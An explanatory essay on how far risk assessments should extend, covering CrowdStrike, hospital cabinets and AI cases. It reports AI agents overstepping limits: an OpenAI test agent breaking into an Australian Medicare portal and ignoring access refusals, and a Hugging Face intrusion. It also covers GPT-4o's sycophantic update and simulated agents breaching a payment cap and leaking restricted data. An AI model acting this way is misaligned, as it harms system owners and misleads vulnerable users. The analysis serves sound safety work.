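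The hospital had carried out no formal risk assessment. Its planners accepted that a cabinet might jam but didn't consider what would follow, because most drugs aren't urgent and the department had a "crash cart", a wheeled chest of drugs for patients whose hearts have stopped. This patient's heart had not stopped, and the cart lacked some of the drugs she needed to keep it from stopping. If the planners had walked through one such case with an emergency nurse, they could have found the gap and put a few more drugs on the cart. Nurses and emergency doctors had raised objections, but they weren't on the planning team. The hospital's leaders, who faced a financial crisis and hoped the cabinets would save money, treated the objectors as obstructive.

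The hospital's staff disagreed about what the incident meant. Some thought it proved the system safe because people had coped and nobody was harmed, while nurses stopped trusting the cabinets and began hoarding drugs. *Setting a Safety Boundary*, a guide to defining what a safety analysis covers, attributes the dispute to different boundaries. The clinicians judged the equipment without their own rescue effort and found it unreliable, while the managers counted the staff as part of the system and found that it worked. Neither group had said whether the patient was inside the boundary.

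Both judgements were defensible given their assumptions, but the managers' has a practical flaw. If the hospital counts nurses' improvisation as a barrier, it should assess that barrier like any other, including on a night when fewer nurses are on duty.

An AI agent's safe state can also cause harm downstream. If the payments agent refuses a change because it is unsure, and the change is an urgent repair, the merchants stay offline. An assessment that ends at the agent would still score the refusal as the cautious choice.

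### The same failure strikes everywhere at once: CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company sent 10 to 12 small updates a day that described new methods of attack. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent a faulty one, and computers around the world began to crash.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the software on each computer supplied 20 pieces of information for this type of update to examine, but the company's definition of the type listed 21. Earlier tests and updates had accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never had to read it. The new update required a specific value, so the software tried to read a 21st item, went past the end of its list, and crashed Windows. The tool that checked updates before release missed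 the error because it was also built for 21.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, which Microsoft put at less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages*. At first, technicians had to repair each computer by hand.

The CrowdStrike outage affected people who had never heard of the company. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reports 3,000 cancelled flights and 11,800 delayed. At a hearing published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), one member cited the insurance firm Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

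In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals for which they had data. Of 1,098 affected services, 239 were direct patient services, such as fetal monitoring and access to scans. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days. The researchers measured disruption by checking which hospital systems responded over the internet, so they can't say how many patients were harmed.

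CrowdStrike's analysis of an update ended with whether the file was valid. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company trusted the faulty file because its type had passed a stress test in March, the checking tool had approved it, and earlier updates of the same type had worked. These reasons concern how likely a fault was, but not how many computers a faulty file would reach before anyone noticed.

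CrowdStrike already released new program code in stages, first to its own staff, then to volunteers, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It sent the daily updates to all customers in one session because it classed them as configuration rather than code, although a faulty update of either kind could crash a computer.

A large-scale failure also takes away people's alternatives. Passengers can't easily rebook with another airline, or ambulances go to another hospital, if the same failure has struck there too. Similarly, a flaw in a widely used AI model could disable a merchant's second card reader along with the first. Few customers are likely to have planned for this. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that US federal agencies don't always prepare and test contingency plans even for ordinary interruptions.

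If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and stopped when those failed, only about 85,000 would have crashed. The company now releases these updates in stages and lets customers delay or refuse them. Customers who wait have less protection against the newest attacks, but these crashes came quickly, so even a short pause after the first stage would have prevented most of the damage.

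### Unreasonable when drawn, or wrong only in hindsight

The route the effects took is obvious after an accident, but beforehand it was one of a great many possible routes. Lions notes that reviewers on a programme the size of Ariane 5 deal successfully with thousands of potential failures, and people forget those. The five cases are also a biased sample, because inquiries are held only when a boundary fails. They show how an exclusion can fail, but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

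It is fairer to judge a boundary by what the people who drew it knew, or could have found out with reasonable effort. It would be unfair to blame the hospital's planners for missing the flood of messages. Wears and Cook think that such interactions are almost impossible to foresee except in very general terms, and nobody ever established why this one happened. But the planners didn't need to foresee the cause to consider the effect, because a cabinet that won't open when a patient needs a drug immediately is the same problem whether the cause is a flood of messages, a jammed drawer or a power cut. They knew that a cabinet could jam, and staff who understood the consequences had objected, so ending the analysis there was unreasonable even at the time.

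In CrowdStrike's case too, the specific mistake (a missing 21st input) was obscure, but a bad update was easy to foresee. In 2007 another security company, Symantec, crashed its customers' computers with a faulty update, and afterwards it began releasing updates in stages. CrowdStrike could point to a decade without such an incident, and its representative at the hearing, Adam Meyers, didn't believe that other companies treated this kind of update as code. But a clean record isn't evidence that a faulty update will do little damage, and CrowdStrike's own practice with code suggests that it understood this.

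Assessing the Fukushima reactors only one at a time was unreasonable, because a wave high enough to flood one would probably flood the one next to it. Analysts could see this even though experts could disagree in good faith about how high a tsunami might be. Failing to predict the path hydrogen took into Unit 4 was much more excusable. The evacuation deaths fall somewhere between these two cases, because their number was hard to predict but doctors already knew that moving very frail patients is dangerous.

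Boeing is harder to judge because it followed the regulator's guidance, although the industry had been warned several times that the guidance was weak. In 1996 an FAA team reported that the variety of alerts after a major failure could make it difficult for pilots to identify the failure. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and the industry found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. French investigators of a 2009 Air France crash concluded, much as the 1996 team had, that a series of failure messages had not helped the crew work out what was wrong. An engineer who applied the accepted assumptions to another aircraft was arguably behaving reasonably. The FAA and Boeing's management are harder to excuse, since they could have changed the guidance or gone beyond it.

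The 1992 Ariane decision to use stand-ins for the real units in flight simulations comes closest to a mistake visible only in hindsight. Lions accepted that the arguments for it were "technically valid", but held that it was still risky to assume the real units had been proved elsewhere. An engineer could have defended the decision at the time if some other test covered the new trajectory. Leaving the trajectory out of the unit's specification is much harder to defend, because the partners knew the unit would fly on a different rocket and could have required a test with the new flight data years before the launch.

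## AI failures in which effects passed the boundary

AI systems have already caused failures whose effects extended beyond what anyone had tested. Two of the cases below are incidents at OpenAI that had real consequences, but there is no comparison group to show what would have happened otherwise. The rest of the evidence comes from experiments, which allow fair comparisons but mostly use invented tasks where mistakes harm nobody.

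### Stopping at the single response: GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it gave pleasing answers even when they were less honest or useful. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

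OpenAI had tested the update with standard question sets covering maths, coding, conversation and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, and other tests covered answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. Experienced staff also talked to the model. Finally, a small number of users tried it, and OpenAI compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version.

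The results were good, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and the company's written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of release decisions. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users in the trial liked it.

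A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply, but not whether that user is better off after a month of such replies. OpenAI had also added these ratings to its training signals, so the user trial was a poor independent check because it judged the model partly by the same kind of feedback that had helped to shape it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

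OpenAI could have caught some of this without a more distant boundary. A tester could have shown the model a terrible business plan and checked whether it praised the plan, but OpenAI failed to test for this known fault. However, no test of single replies could show what weeks of agreement do to someone who is becoming delusional or has stopped talking to friends. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones.

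In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people might be at risk. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that month, so these shares come to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, though the groups may overlap.

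The figures don't show that ChatGPT harmed any of these people. Many would have been in crisis anyway, and people who use a chatbot for everything will use it in a crisis too. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are so rare that they are hard to detect and measure. Ordinary testing could therefore miss the problem. By these estimates, a tester who followed 1,000 randomly chosen users for a week would expect to find only one or two with signs of suicidal planning.

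OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. This moves the boundary closer to the user, but the tests still measure what the model writes, not what happens to the user. Grading the replies is also difficult. Clinicians who judged the same replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. The allegations concern the chatbot in general and do not establish that the April update had these effects.

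### Stopping at human review

Many companies end their analysis at a person who approves the system's output, because they expect that person to catch most mistakes. Researchers can test this expectation by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's suggested diagnoses alongside their usual references, but the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions shown to half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73% on average and the others scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. It was probably larger on the three cases with errors, since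 neither group saw deliberate errors on the other three.

Shaw and Nave found a similar pattern among members of the public in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Across three experiments, 1,372 people solved short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Most could ask an AI assistant for help, and the researchers secretly controlled whether its answers were right. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without the assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People did better when they were paid for correct answers and told how they had done, but wrong advice still made their performance worse.

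The design of the review also affects how many AI errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. When people had to correct the errors they flagged, they accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because flagging an error meant extra work. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who liked it, and attitude towards AI predicted performance better than age or other demographics did.

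Expert review worked fairly well in a study of computer-assisted pathology by Rosbach and colleagues (2025). They asked 28 trained experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall. Wrong advice overturned an initially correct judgement at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

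The studies differ too much to compare their numbers directly, but together they suggest that review works better when reviewers can form their own view, doubt the system and reject its output without much extra work. A short course on AI is not enough to prepare reviewers. The studies do not show that review is useless, since even the doctors who received wrong advice got most of their diagnoses right.

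An assessor who wants to end the assessment at a human reviewer therefore needs to know how often the reviewer catches wrong outputs. The reviewer's overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose the payments agent approves 1,000 changes and five of them are bad. An engineer who accepts every change is right 99.5% of the time but catches none of the five bad ones.

### Stopping at one agent's output

When several AI agents work together, an assessor may test each one separately and stop there. *EAIR* shows how much this can miss. In one of its simulated companies, a customer wants an 18% discount for renewing a contract. A finance manager is personally inclined to support it, but the pricing committee that has to decide has never seen the request. Only one agent can read the discussion, and it writes a summary. Other agents use the summary to update the customer's record and the sales forecast,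 and to write an email to the customer.

The researchers ran this workflow 150 times, using ten AI models. The documents misstated the scope of the request in only 0% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the stage. But 137 of the 146 first summaries that the researchers could score (93.8%) dropped the uncertainty in the manager's opinion.

Only three of the first agent's 146 summaries misstated whether the committee had decided. The next agent had to choose one of four statuses for the customer's record, none of which meant "one person likes the idea", though it could add a note of up to 200 characters. The record misstated the decision in 43 of 150 runs, as did 25 of the 100 final emails that the researchers could score on this point. An assessor who checked only the first agent's summaries would have found the error in about 2% of them, although it was in 25% of the scored emails.

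It isn't obvious which agent to blame for such an error. *EAIR* distinguishes between copying an error and contributing to it, based on a more general rule. A handoff contributes if it changes the error's content, standing, reach or consequences, or if it lets the error through at a point where somebody had assigned a check.

In the discount example, the summary contributes because it makes a tentative opinion look settled. The customer record contributes if it lists that opinion as a completed review. A forecasting agent that just copies the false status contributes only if its job included checking that status.

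*EAIR* counts a case as a failure of the interaction only if it meets two further conditions. The harm named in advance, such as a false statement reaching the customer, must occur, and the log must contain the steps that link the handoff to that harm. If the log lacks those steps, the researchers leave the case undecided rather than treat it as harmless.

A handoff can contribute to a failure even when every agent stays within its own limits. In another of the simulations, service agents could each pay a customer up to $20 in compensation, but company policy capped the total at $40 per quarter. In one run, payments of $15, $20 and $5 had already reached the cap. Two more agents looked at that history and then paid $10 and $15, bringing the total to $65. Agents broke the cap this way in 47 of 60 runs. A test that compared each payment with the $20 limit would have passed every payment.

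These percentages don't predict what would happen in a real company. The researchers designed the workflows to make failures visible, for example by giving the agents a form with no suitable status. The rates also varied by model. Errors reached the customer in 7% of runs for one model and 60% for another, with only 15 runs each. The increase from one stage to the next is more informative than the rates because it occurred within the same set of runs.

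### Stopping at the developer's own environment: the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending in an internal test. The agent ran on an unreleased model without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

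It may well be reasonable to put fewer safeguards on a model that no customer can use if it only answers its developer's questions. But an agent with internet access can affect people who have never used it, so restricting its use to the company does not limit who is exposed.

Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, was the organisation most directly affected. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw non-public statistics and the names of internal files. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) named three other public bodies that the government thought might be affected: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and Victoria's health department. As of September, nobody had confirmed this. Documents the government later gave to parliament describe the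 agent's attempt to get non-public data from the institute as unsuccessful.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used those documents to reconstruct what happened afterwards. The dates below are in Australian time, so some American accounts put the breach a day earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
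| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date, after reviewing old tests and training runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | The government announces it | 97 |

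For the first 54 days, apparently neither OpenAI nor the government's own systems detected what OpenAI's agent had done. OpenAI then took another 29 days to notify anyone, a delay it attributed to validating and investigating the facts. It emailed an address where members of the public report security problems, and the agency's staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check. All that time, the portal stayed open to anyone else who found the same weakness.

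OpenAI and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, both thought the direct effects were small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, or deleted anything. In November, Albanese called the direct implications "minor" but the incident itself "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

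Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, quote Albanese's complaint that the agent met several blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer". He also objected to the delay. An assessment that counted only exposed patient records as harm would have scored the breach close to zero, leaving out the government's loss of control over its systems, the time its staff spent investigating, and the damage to public trust in a valued service.

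OpenAI came to accept much of this view. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in October and described the breach as accidental and "not super sophisticated". He also said the company had learned to notify people even when it had only partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. OpenAI promised to tell affected parties immediately, monitor the training of new models more closely and review its agents' tests going back to November 2025.

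OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that they could decide whether to notify. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce a law in 2027 making such reports compulsory. That law would be a further downstream effect of a test that was supposed to stay inside the company.

### Effects that went no further

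The Medicare breach could have been much worse if the portal had held more sensitive data. Richard Marles, the defence minister, told reporters that it contained no individual claims, bank details or medical histories, only combined figures on how Australians use healthcare. Keeping the statistics separate from the records worked as a barrier, though nobody seems to have designed it with AI agents in mind. Unlike the access controls, apparently, this barrier didn't depend on the agent obeying a refusal.

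OpenAI could reverse the sycophancy update, but doing so didn't undo anything users had already done on the model's advice. The company saw by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong, changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The worst of the behaviour lasted less than a week.

Many errors in the *EAIR* experiments also stopped before they reached anyone. In the discount workflow, later steps caught 60 of the 96 cases in which a handoff contained incorrect information. In 149 of 240 runs of a contract-review workflow, agents bypassed the only reviewer who could open the company's policies, but the full chain of failures reached final approval in only six runs.

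Other barriers hardly worked. In a simulation about confidential records, an employee asked an assistant agent an ordinary planning question, and the assistant consulted a specialist agent that had access to more than the employee was allowed to see. The specialist disclosed restricted information in 73 of 90 runs, and the assistant passed it on in 70 of those. The specialist could have asked what the employee was permitted to know, but never did. In the 30 runs about personnel records, performance ratings reached the employee in 21 runs, but salaries never did. The models seem to have treated salaries as obviously private, which is a weak safeguard for other kinds of data.

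A more dependable fix was to send the employee's permissions along with the question. In 20 new runs with this fix, no restricted information reached the employee, and the assistant still answered the question every time. Across all five simulations, repairs of this kind left three failures in 100 runs, all in the discount workflow. The runs used only one model setup, and the samples were small enough that zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. New audits of the repaired workflows also found 30 other possible problems, so repairing a handoff doesn't make the whole workflow safe.

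*EAIR* records caught errors separately from harm that occurred, so a company can see which barriers caught the errors. If the company counted only final outcomes, it could not tell whether a workflow was sound or had avoided harm by luck.

### What AI changes, and what is ordinary engineering failure

Much of what went wrong would be familiar to an engineer who has never worked with AI. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, though its staff had already discussed the problem, and it let good measurements outweigh testers' doubts. OpenAI thought the changes in the April update had each looked beneficial separately but may have caused the sycophancy together, much as components can pass their own tests and fail when connected. The software developer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account of the episode to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in a chatbot's personality.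 In the Medicare case, the notice went to a mailbox that staff checked once a day.

Running many identical copies of a system isn't new, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. OpenAI noted in April 2025 that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, all with the same default personality. The failure of the sycophantic ChatGPT model seems different because it was harder to see. The CrowdStrike update crashed computers immediately, whereas the sycophantic model went first to a small group of users, who liked it. Releasing in stages helps only if someone measures the relevant harm during the early stages.

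Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, argues that the most serious gaps arise when another system treats an AI system's uncertain output as fact. Iyer's main example is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used no AI. It averaged people's income, treated the averages as their actual fortnightly earnings, and raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts.

Iyer's conclusion comes from scoring imagined incidents against typical team structures. It assumes that teams building AI agents have no named owner for these connections, so a company that appoints one may do better. But AI probably makes the problem more common. In many conventional systems, a reading can carry a separate marker for whether it is valid, which the next system can check automatically. A language model often expresses doubt in a few words, such as "probably" or "if the committee agrees",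 and *EAIR* found that these words were nearly always missing from the first summary.

The clearest difference from ordinary software is that an agent chooses its own actions. An engineer can usually read such software's code and settings and list the outside systems it will contact. The agent told to research medical spending entered a government server while pursuing that task, though nothing in the instruction suggested it would. The assigned task is therefore a poor guide to where such an agent's effects could end. An assessor would do better to start with everything the agent can reach, including systems that are supposed to refuse it access, and ask what would happen if it ignored the refusal.

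## Recording the boundary, handing over the rest and knowing when to move it

Even a good stopping point helps only the people who know where it is. If nobody writes it down, next year's assessor can't judge whether it still makes sense. The payments company can solve most of this problem by recording the stopping point on a single page, sending that page to the people affected, and reviewing it when something changes.

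### What to write down

Railway engineers already record much of what such a page needs. Under the European method for assessing changes to a railway, whoever proposes a change first writes a system definition. According to *Practical examples on CSM-RA* (Castellani, 2017), a training course from the French railway company SNCF, this definition includes the system's boundary, its links with other systems and people, existing safety measures, and any assumptions that limit the validity of the assessment. Ziosi and colleagues want AI companies' risk registers to record scope and assumptions too, along with changes to the register.

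A statement of a terminal boundary should add what lies on the far side. It needs eight entries:

1. the last effect assessed, and the decision that the assessment supports
2. known effects beyond it, including those that nobody has estimated
3. the reason for stopping
4. the barriers that the assessment relies on, and who runs each one
5. a rough omitted share, given as a range
6. the party that takes over beyond the boundary
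7. proof that this party accepted
8. the events that would reopen the question

The seventh entry is probably the hardest to fill in, because it requires a reply from someone outside the company, and an unanswered email shows only that the company sent it.

Existing rules on responsibility mostly cover roles inside the developer. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to allocate four internal jobs: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a detailed checklist for doing so. But a developer could fill all four jobs well and still have nobody responsible for what happens to its customers' customers.

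### How railway suppliers pass on their assumptions

The designer of a signalling product often doesn't know exactly how a railway will use it and has to make assumptions. A safety-related application condition turns such an assumption into a requirement for the user. In effect, the supplier promises that the product is safe as long as the railway meets the conditions. Risktec's *CSM-RA and EN 50126* explains that the project's hazard record then holds the evidence that somebody has met each condition, and that conditions on daily operation usually pass to the train company.

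Castellani's worked example is a device on a train that warns the driver when an axle box overheats. Overheating can cause a fire or a derailment. The assessment covers only the device and leaves the driver's possible mistakes to the train company's safety management. The train company and the track owner also have to agree on where an overheating train should stop, how slowly it should travel there, and whether to halt trains on neighbouring tracks in case a fire spreads.

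The assessment also assumes that the existing detectors beside the track stay in use. If somebody removes them, the device on the train is no longer safe enough, even though it has not changed.

Europe's Rail used the same practice in its study of automatic trains. The team relied on barriers that it expects systems outside its three software modules to provide, and listed them as application conditions. It also recorded assumptions, such as that the train's horn is tested every day and that no safety-relevant function outside the driving module uses the train data this module collects. Another team could break the second assumption by using the data in such a function, and wouldn't know that this mattered without having seen the list.

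Conditions can fail because nobody follows them up. An earlier project gave the designers of the automatic train a list of hazards but had little other contact with them. The designers dealt with only some of the hazards, and gaps in version 0.3.0 of the specification remained in version 1.0.0. The later team called this a lesson learnt, but it didn't know whether anyone had planned the work needed to put its own findings into the design or combine them with three related safety studies.

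The two sides may also mean different things by a complete list of hazards. Risktec points out that a train company must look for all reasonably foreseeable hazards, whereas suppliers follow a standard under which they should not catalogue every trivial one. A supplier can therefore leave out a minor hazard without breaching the standard, and the train company might assume that the hazard doesn't exist.

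Even a condition that everyone accepts and follows can fail if the check it requires is unreliable. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes how four trains in Wales ran without temporary speed limits one morning in October 2017 because the signalling system had not sent them. One train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where the limit was 30 km/h to give people on the crossing enough warning. No accident resulted. According to Network Rail's summary of the same title, the signalling computer had restarted the evening before without loading the limits, but a screen showed them as loaded. Requiring signallers to check that screen after every restart would not have revealed that the limits were missing.

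Reviewing safety documents late can also be dangerous. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, reviewed the safety documents for warning lights at a level crossing and switched the lights off until it had improved them. Drivers then had to telephone the signaller before crossing. RAIB found that this was a factor in a collision between a tractor and a train in 2016. Network Rail may well have been right to distrust the lights, but an earlier review might have found the problem before anyone depended on them.

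### What AI developers tell the businesses that build on their models

AI developers have no equivalent practice, though the EU's AI Act requires them to pass on some information. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Article 53 requires the developer to give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. The duty began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when it began, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

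An annex lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the developer intends the model for, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use rules, the format of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. The list doesn't include error rates or test results, so a developer could satisfy it without telling the payments company how often the model approves a bad change.

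The duties for high-risk systems are stricter. Providers will have to give users accuracy figures and describe known circumstances that could create risks. They will also need written agreements with their suppliers about information and technical access. Like the duty to manage risks, these duties don't apply yet, and they probably won't cover the payments agent.

Many developers publish more than the law requires in model cards or system cards, which describe intended uses and limitations, though Ziosi and colleagues report that adoption is uneven. Even an excellent card describes the developer's tests and not the customer's servers, so the payments company still has to test the agent on the company's own past changes.

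The company also can't find out some things by testing, such as how many of its competitors use the same model, or whether another customer has already seen the error that will stop its payments next month. It may not know when the model changes, either. Iyer cites a study that measured changes in the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, when OpenAI was not open about its updates. Iyer suggests that teams build a way to detect model changes instead of relying on a record of them. The payments company could run the same 200 old changes through the agent every night and look for answers that differ from the day before.

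Developers could also borrow the railway practice. A condition might read: "We tested this model on changes written by people. Do not let it approve changes written by other AI agents until you have tested that yourself." A developer can't collect signatures from millions of users, but it could ask for them from the much smaller number of businesses that let a model control payments or hospital equipment.

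### Incident reports as a check on the boundary

A boundary statement can only list effects that somebody has thought of. Reports of real incidents can reveal effects it missed, provided someone is required to file them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required such reports for general-purpose AI. California has since added a reporting requirement.

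The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to apply the test to high-risk systems. Under the guidance, a system causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without the system's error, and secondary effects count. In one example, a system misreads a medical scan, a doctor relies on that reading and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient suffers. In another, a system wrongly marks someone as unreliable and a lender refuses them a loan. In a third, a system discards well-qualified job applicants because of their gender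 or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining applicants.

In all three examples, a person or an organisation makes the final decision, and the harm still counts. A provider that ended its risk assessment at the system's output because the doctor decides might therefore have to report a harm it never assessed. It must then investigate the incident, and the investigation must include a risk assessment. This requirement can correct a boundary that was set too close to the failure, but only after someone has been harmed.

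The draft guidance also excludes harm that results from unexpected mistakes by users. A disruption has to be irreversible to qualify, so a two-day payment stoppage wouldn't count, but the permanent loss of transaction records might. Ripple effects help determine whether property damage is serious, so some later losses could count, though lost sales may not count as property here either.

Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if somebody has died. The limit is two days for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and for certain breaches that affect people in several countries. Some reports will go to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these include most reports about high-risk systems built by the same company as the underlying model. A single office that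 receives reports from several countries is more likely to notice if the incidents share a cause.

Under *Article 113* as amended in July 2026, the reporting duty for high-risk systems has applied since August 2, 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, it is unclear whether anybody has to report. The Future of Privacy Forum noted in its summer 2026 update that the Commission had not yet published the final guidance.

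Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the deadlines in the Commission's template include reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, sending an update every four weeks, and submitting a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

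One such breach occurred in July 2026. Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and data, announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own models during an internal test (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena use the case to argue for better information-sharing requirements. OpenAI also informed the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that similar ones in future may not be.

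The public first heard about the attack from its victim. Any company that sets a boundary for its risk assessment should therefore give people outside that boundary an easy way to report effects that reach them, and should assign someone to read the reports.

### When to move the boundary

Five kinds of event should make the payments company look at its boundary again:

- **New users or uses.** A hospital group starts taking payments through the platform, or the company lets the agent manage its fraud filters.
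- **More autonomy.** The agent may now write changes as well as approve them, or may approve them at night when no engineer is working.
- **A changed barrier.** The engineer on call now covers two platforms, or a bank stops supplying merchants with spare card readers.
- **More dependent systems.** The number of merchants doubles, or a city's buses begin to collect fares through the platform.
- **A reported effect from outside.** A supplier calls to complain that it couldn't pay its staff after the last stoppage.

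Smaller changes need a filter. Under the European railway method, a company considers how bad a credible worst case would be, whether the change is new to the company or unusually complex, and whether the company can monitor and reverse it. The company also checks whether several recent minor changes add up to a major one. This last check suits AI agents particularly well, because a company can easily grant one small permission a month and have a very different system after a year. Castellani gives replacing blue paint with red on a railway as an example of a change that doesn't deserve this attention.

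The method leaves the judgement to whoever proposes the change, and that person may not want the extra work. The company can reduce this problem by setting figures in advance, such as a number of merchants.

There is a good case for leaving the boundary alone between such events. In the earlier example of a serious stoppage, the expected loss is $1 million if the assessment ends at the company and $3.4 million if it ends at merchants. If the company extended its boundary to merchants between two annual reports, the risk would appear to have more than tripled even though nothing had got worse. A move in the other direction could hide a real increase. A fixed boundary also makes it harder for anyone to pick the stopping point that gives the answer they want.

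Moving the boundary also costs money, because it requires new evidence and every party that accepted a handover has to agree to a new one. Merchants will probably stop reading the notices if they receive a revised one every month.

When the company moves the boundary, it can fairly easily keep its results comparable by publishing that year's result for both the old and the new stopping point. The work of gathering evidence is a better reason to wait than the loss of comparability, but it becomes a weaker one once somebody reports an effect that the statement doesn't mention, because the report already provides part of that evidence.

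### A statement for the payments agent

The statement below uses the invented figures for a serious stoppage and some further invented details. In this example, a human check on every approval costs $300,000 a year and prevents one serious stoppage every five years.

| Entry | Payments agent, version 3, December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether an engineer should check every approval. Do not use this assessment to choose between AI models. |
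| Last effect assessed | Merchants lose card sales while the platform is down. |
| Known effects beyond it | Merchants pay suppliers late, and some suppliers may close. Public services can't collect fees. Other payment companies that use the same model may stop at the same time. |
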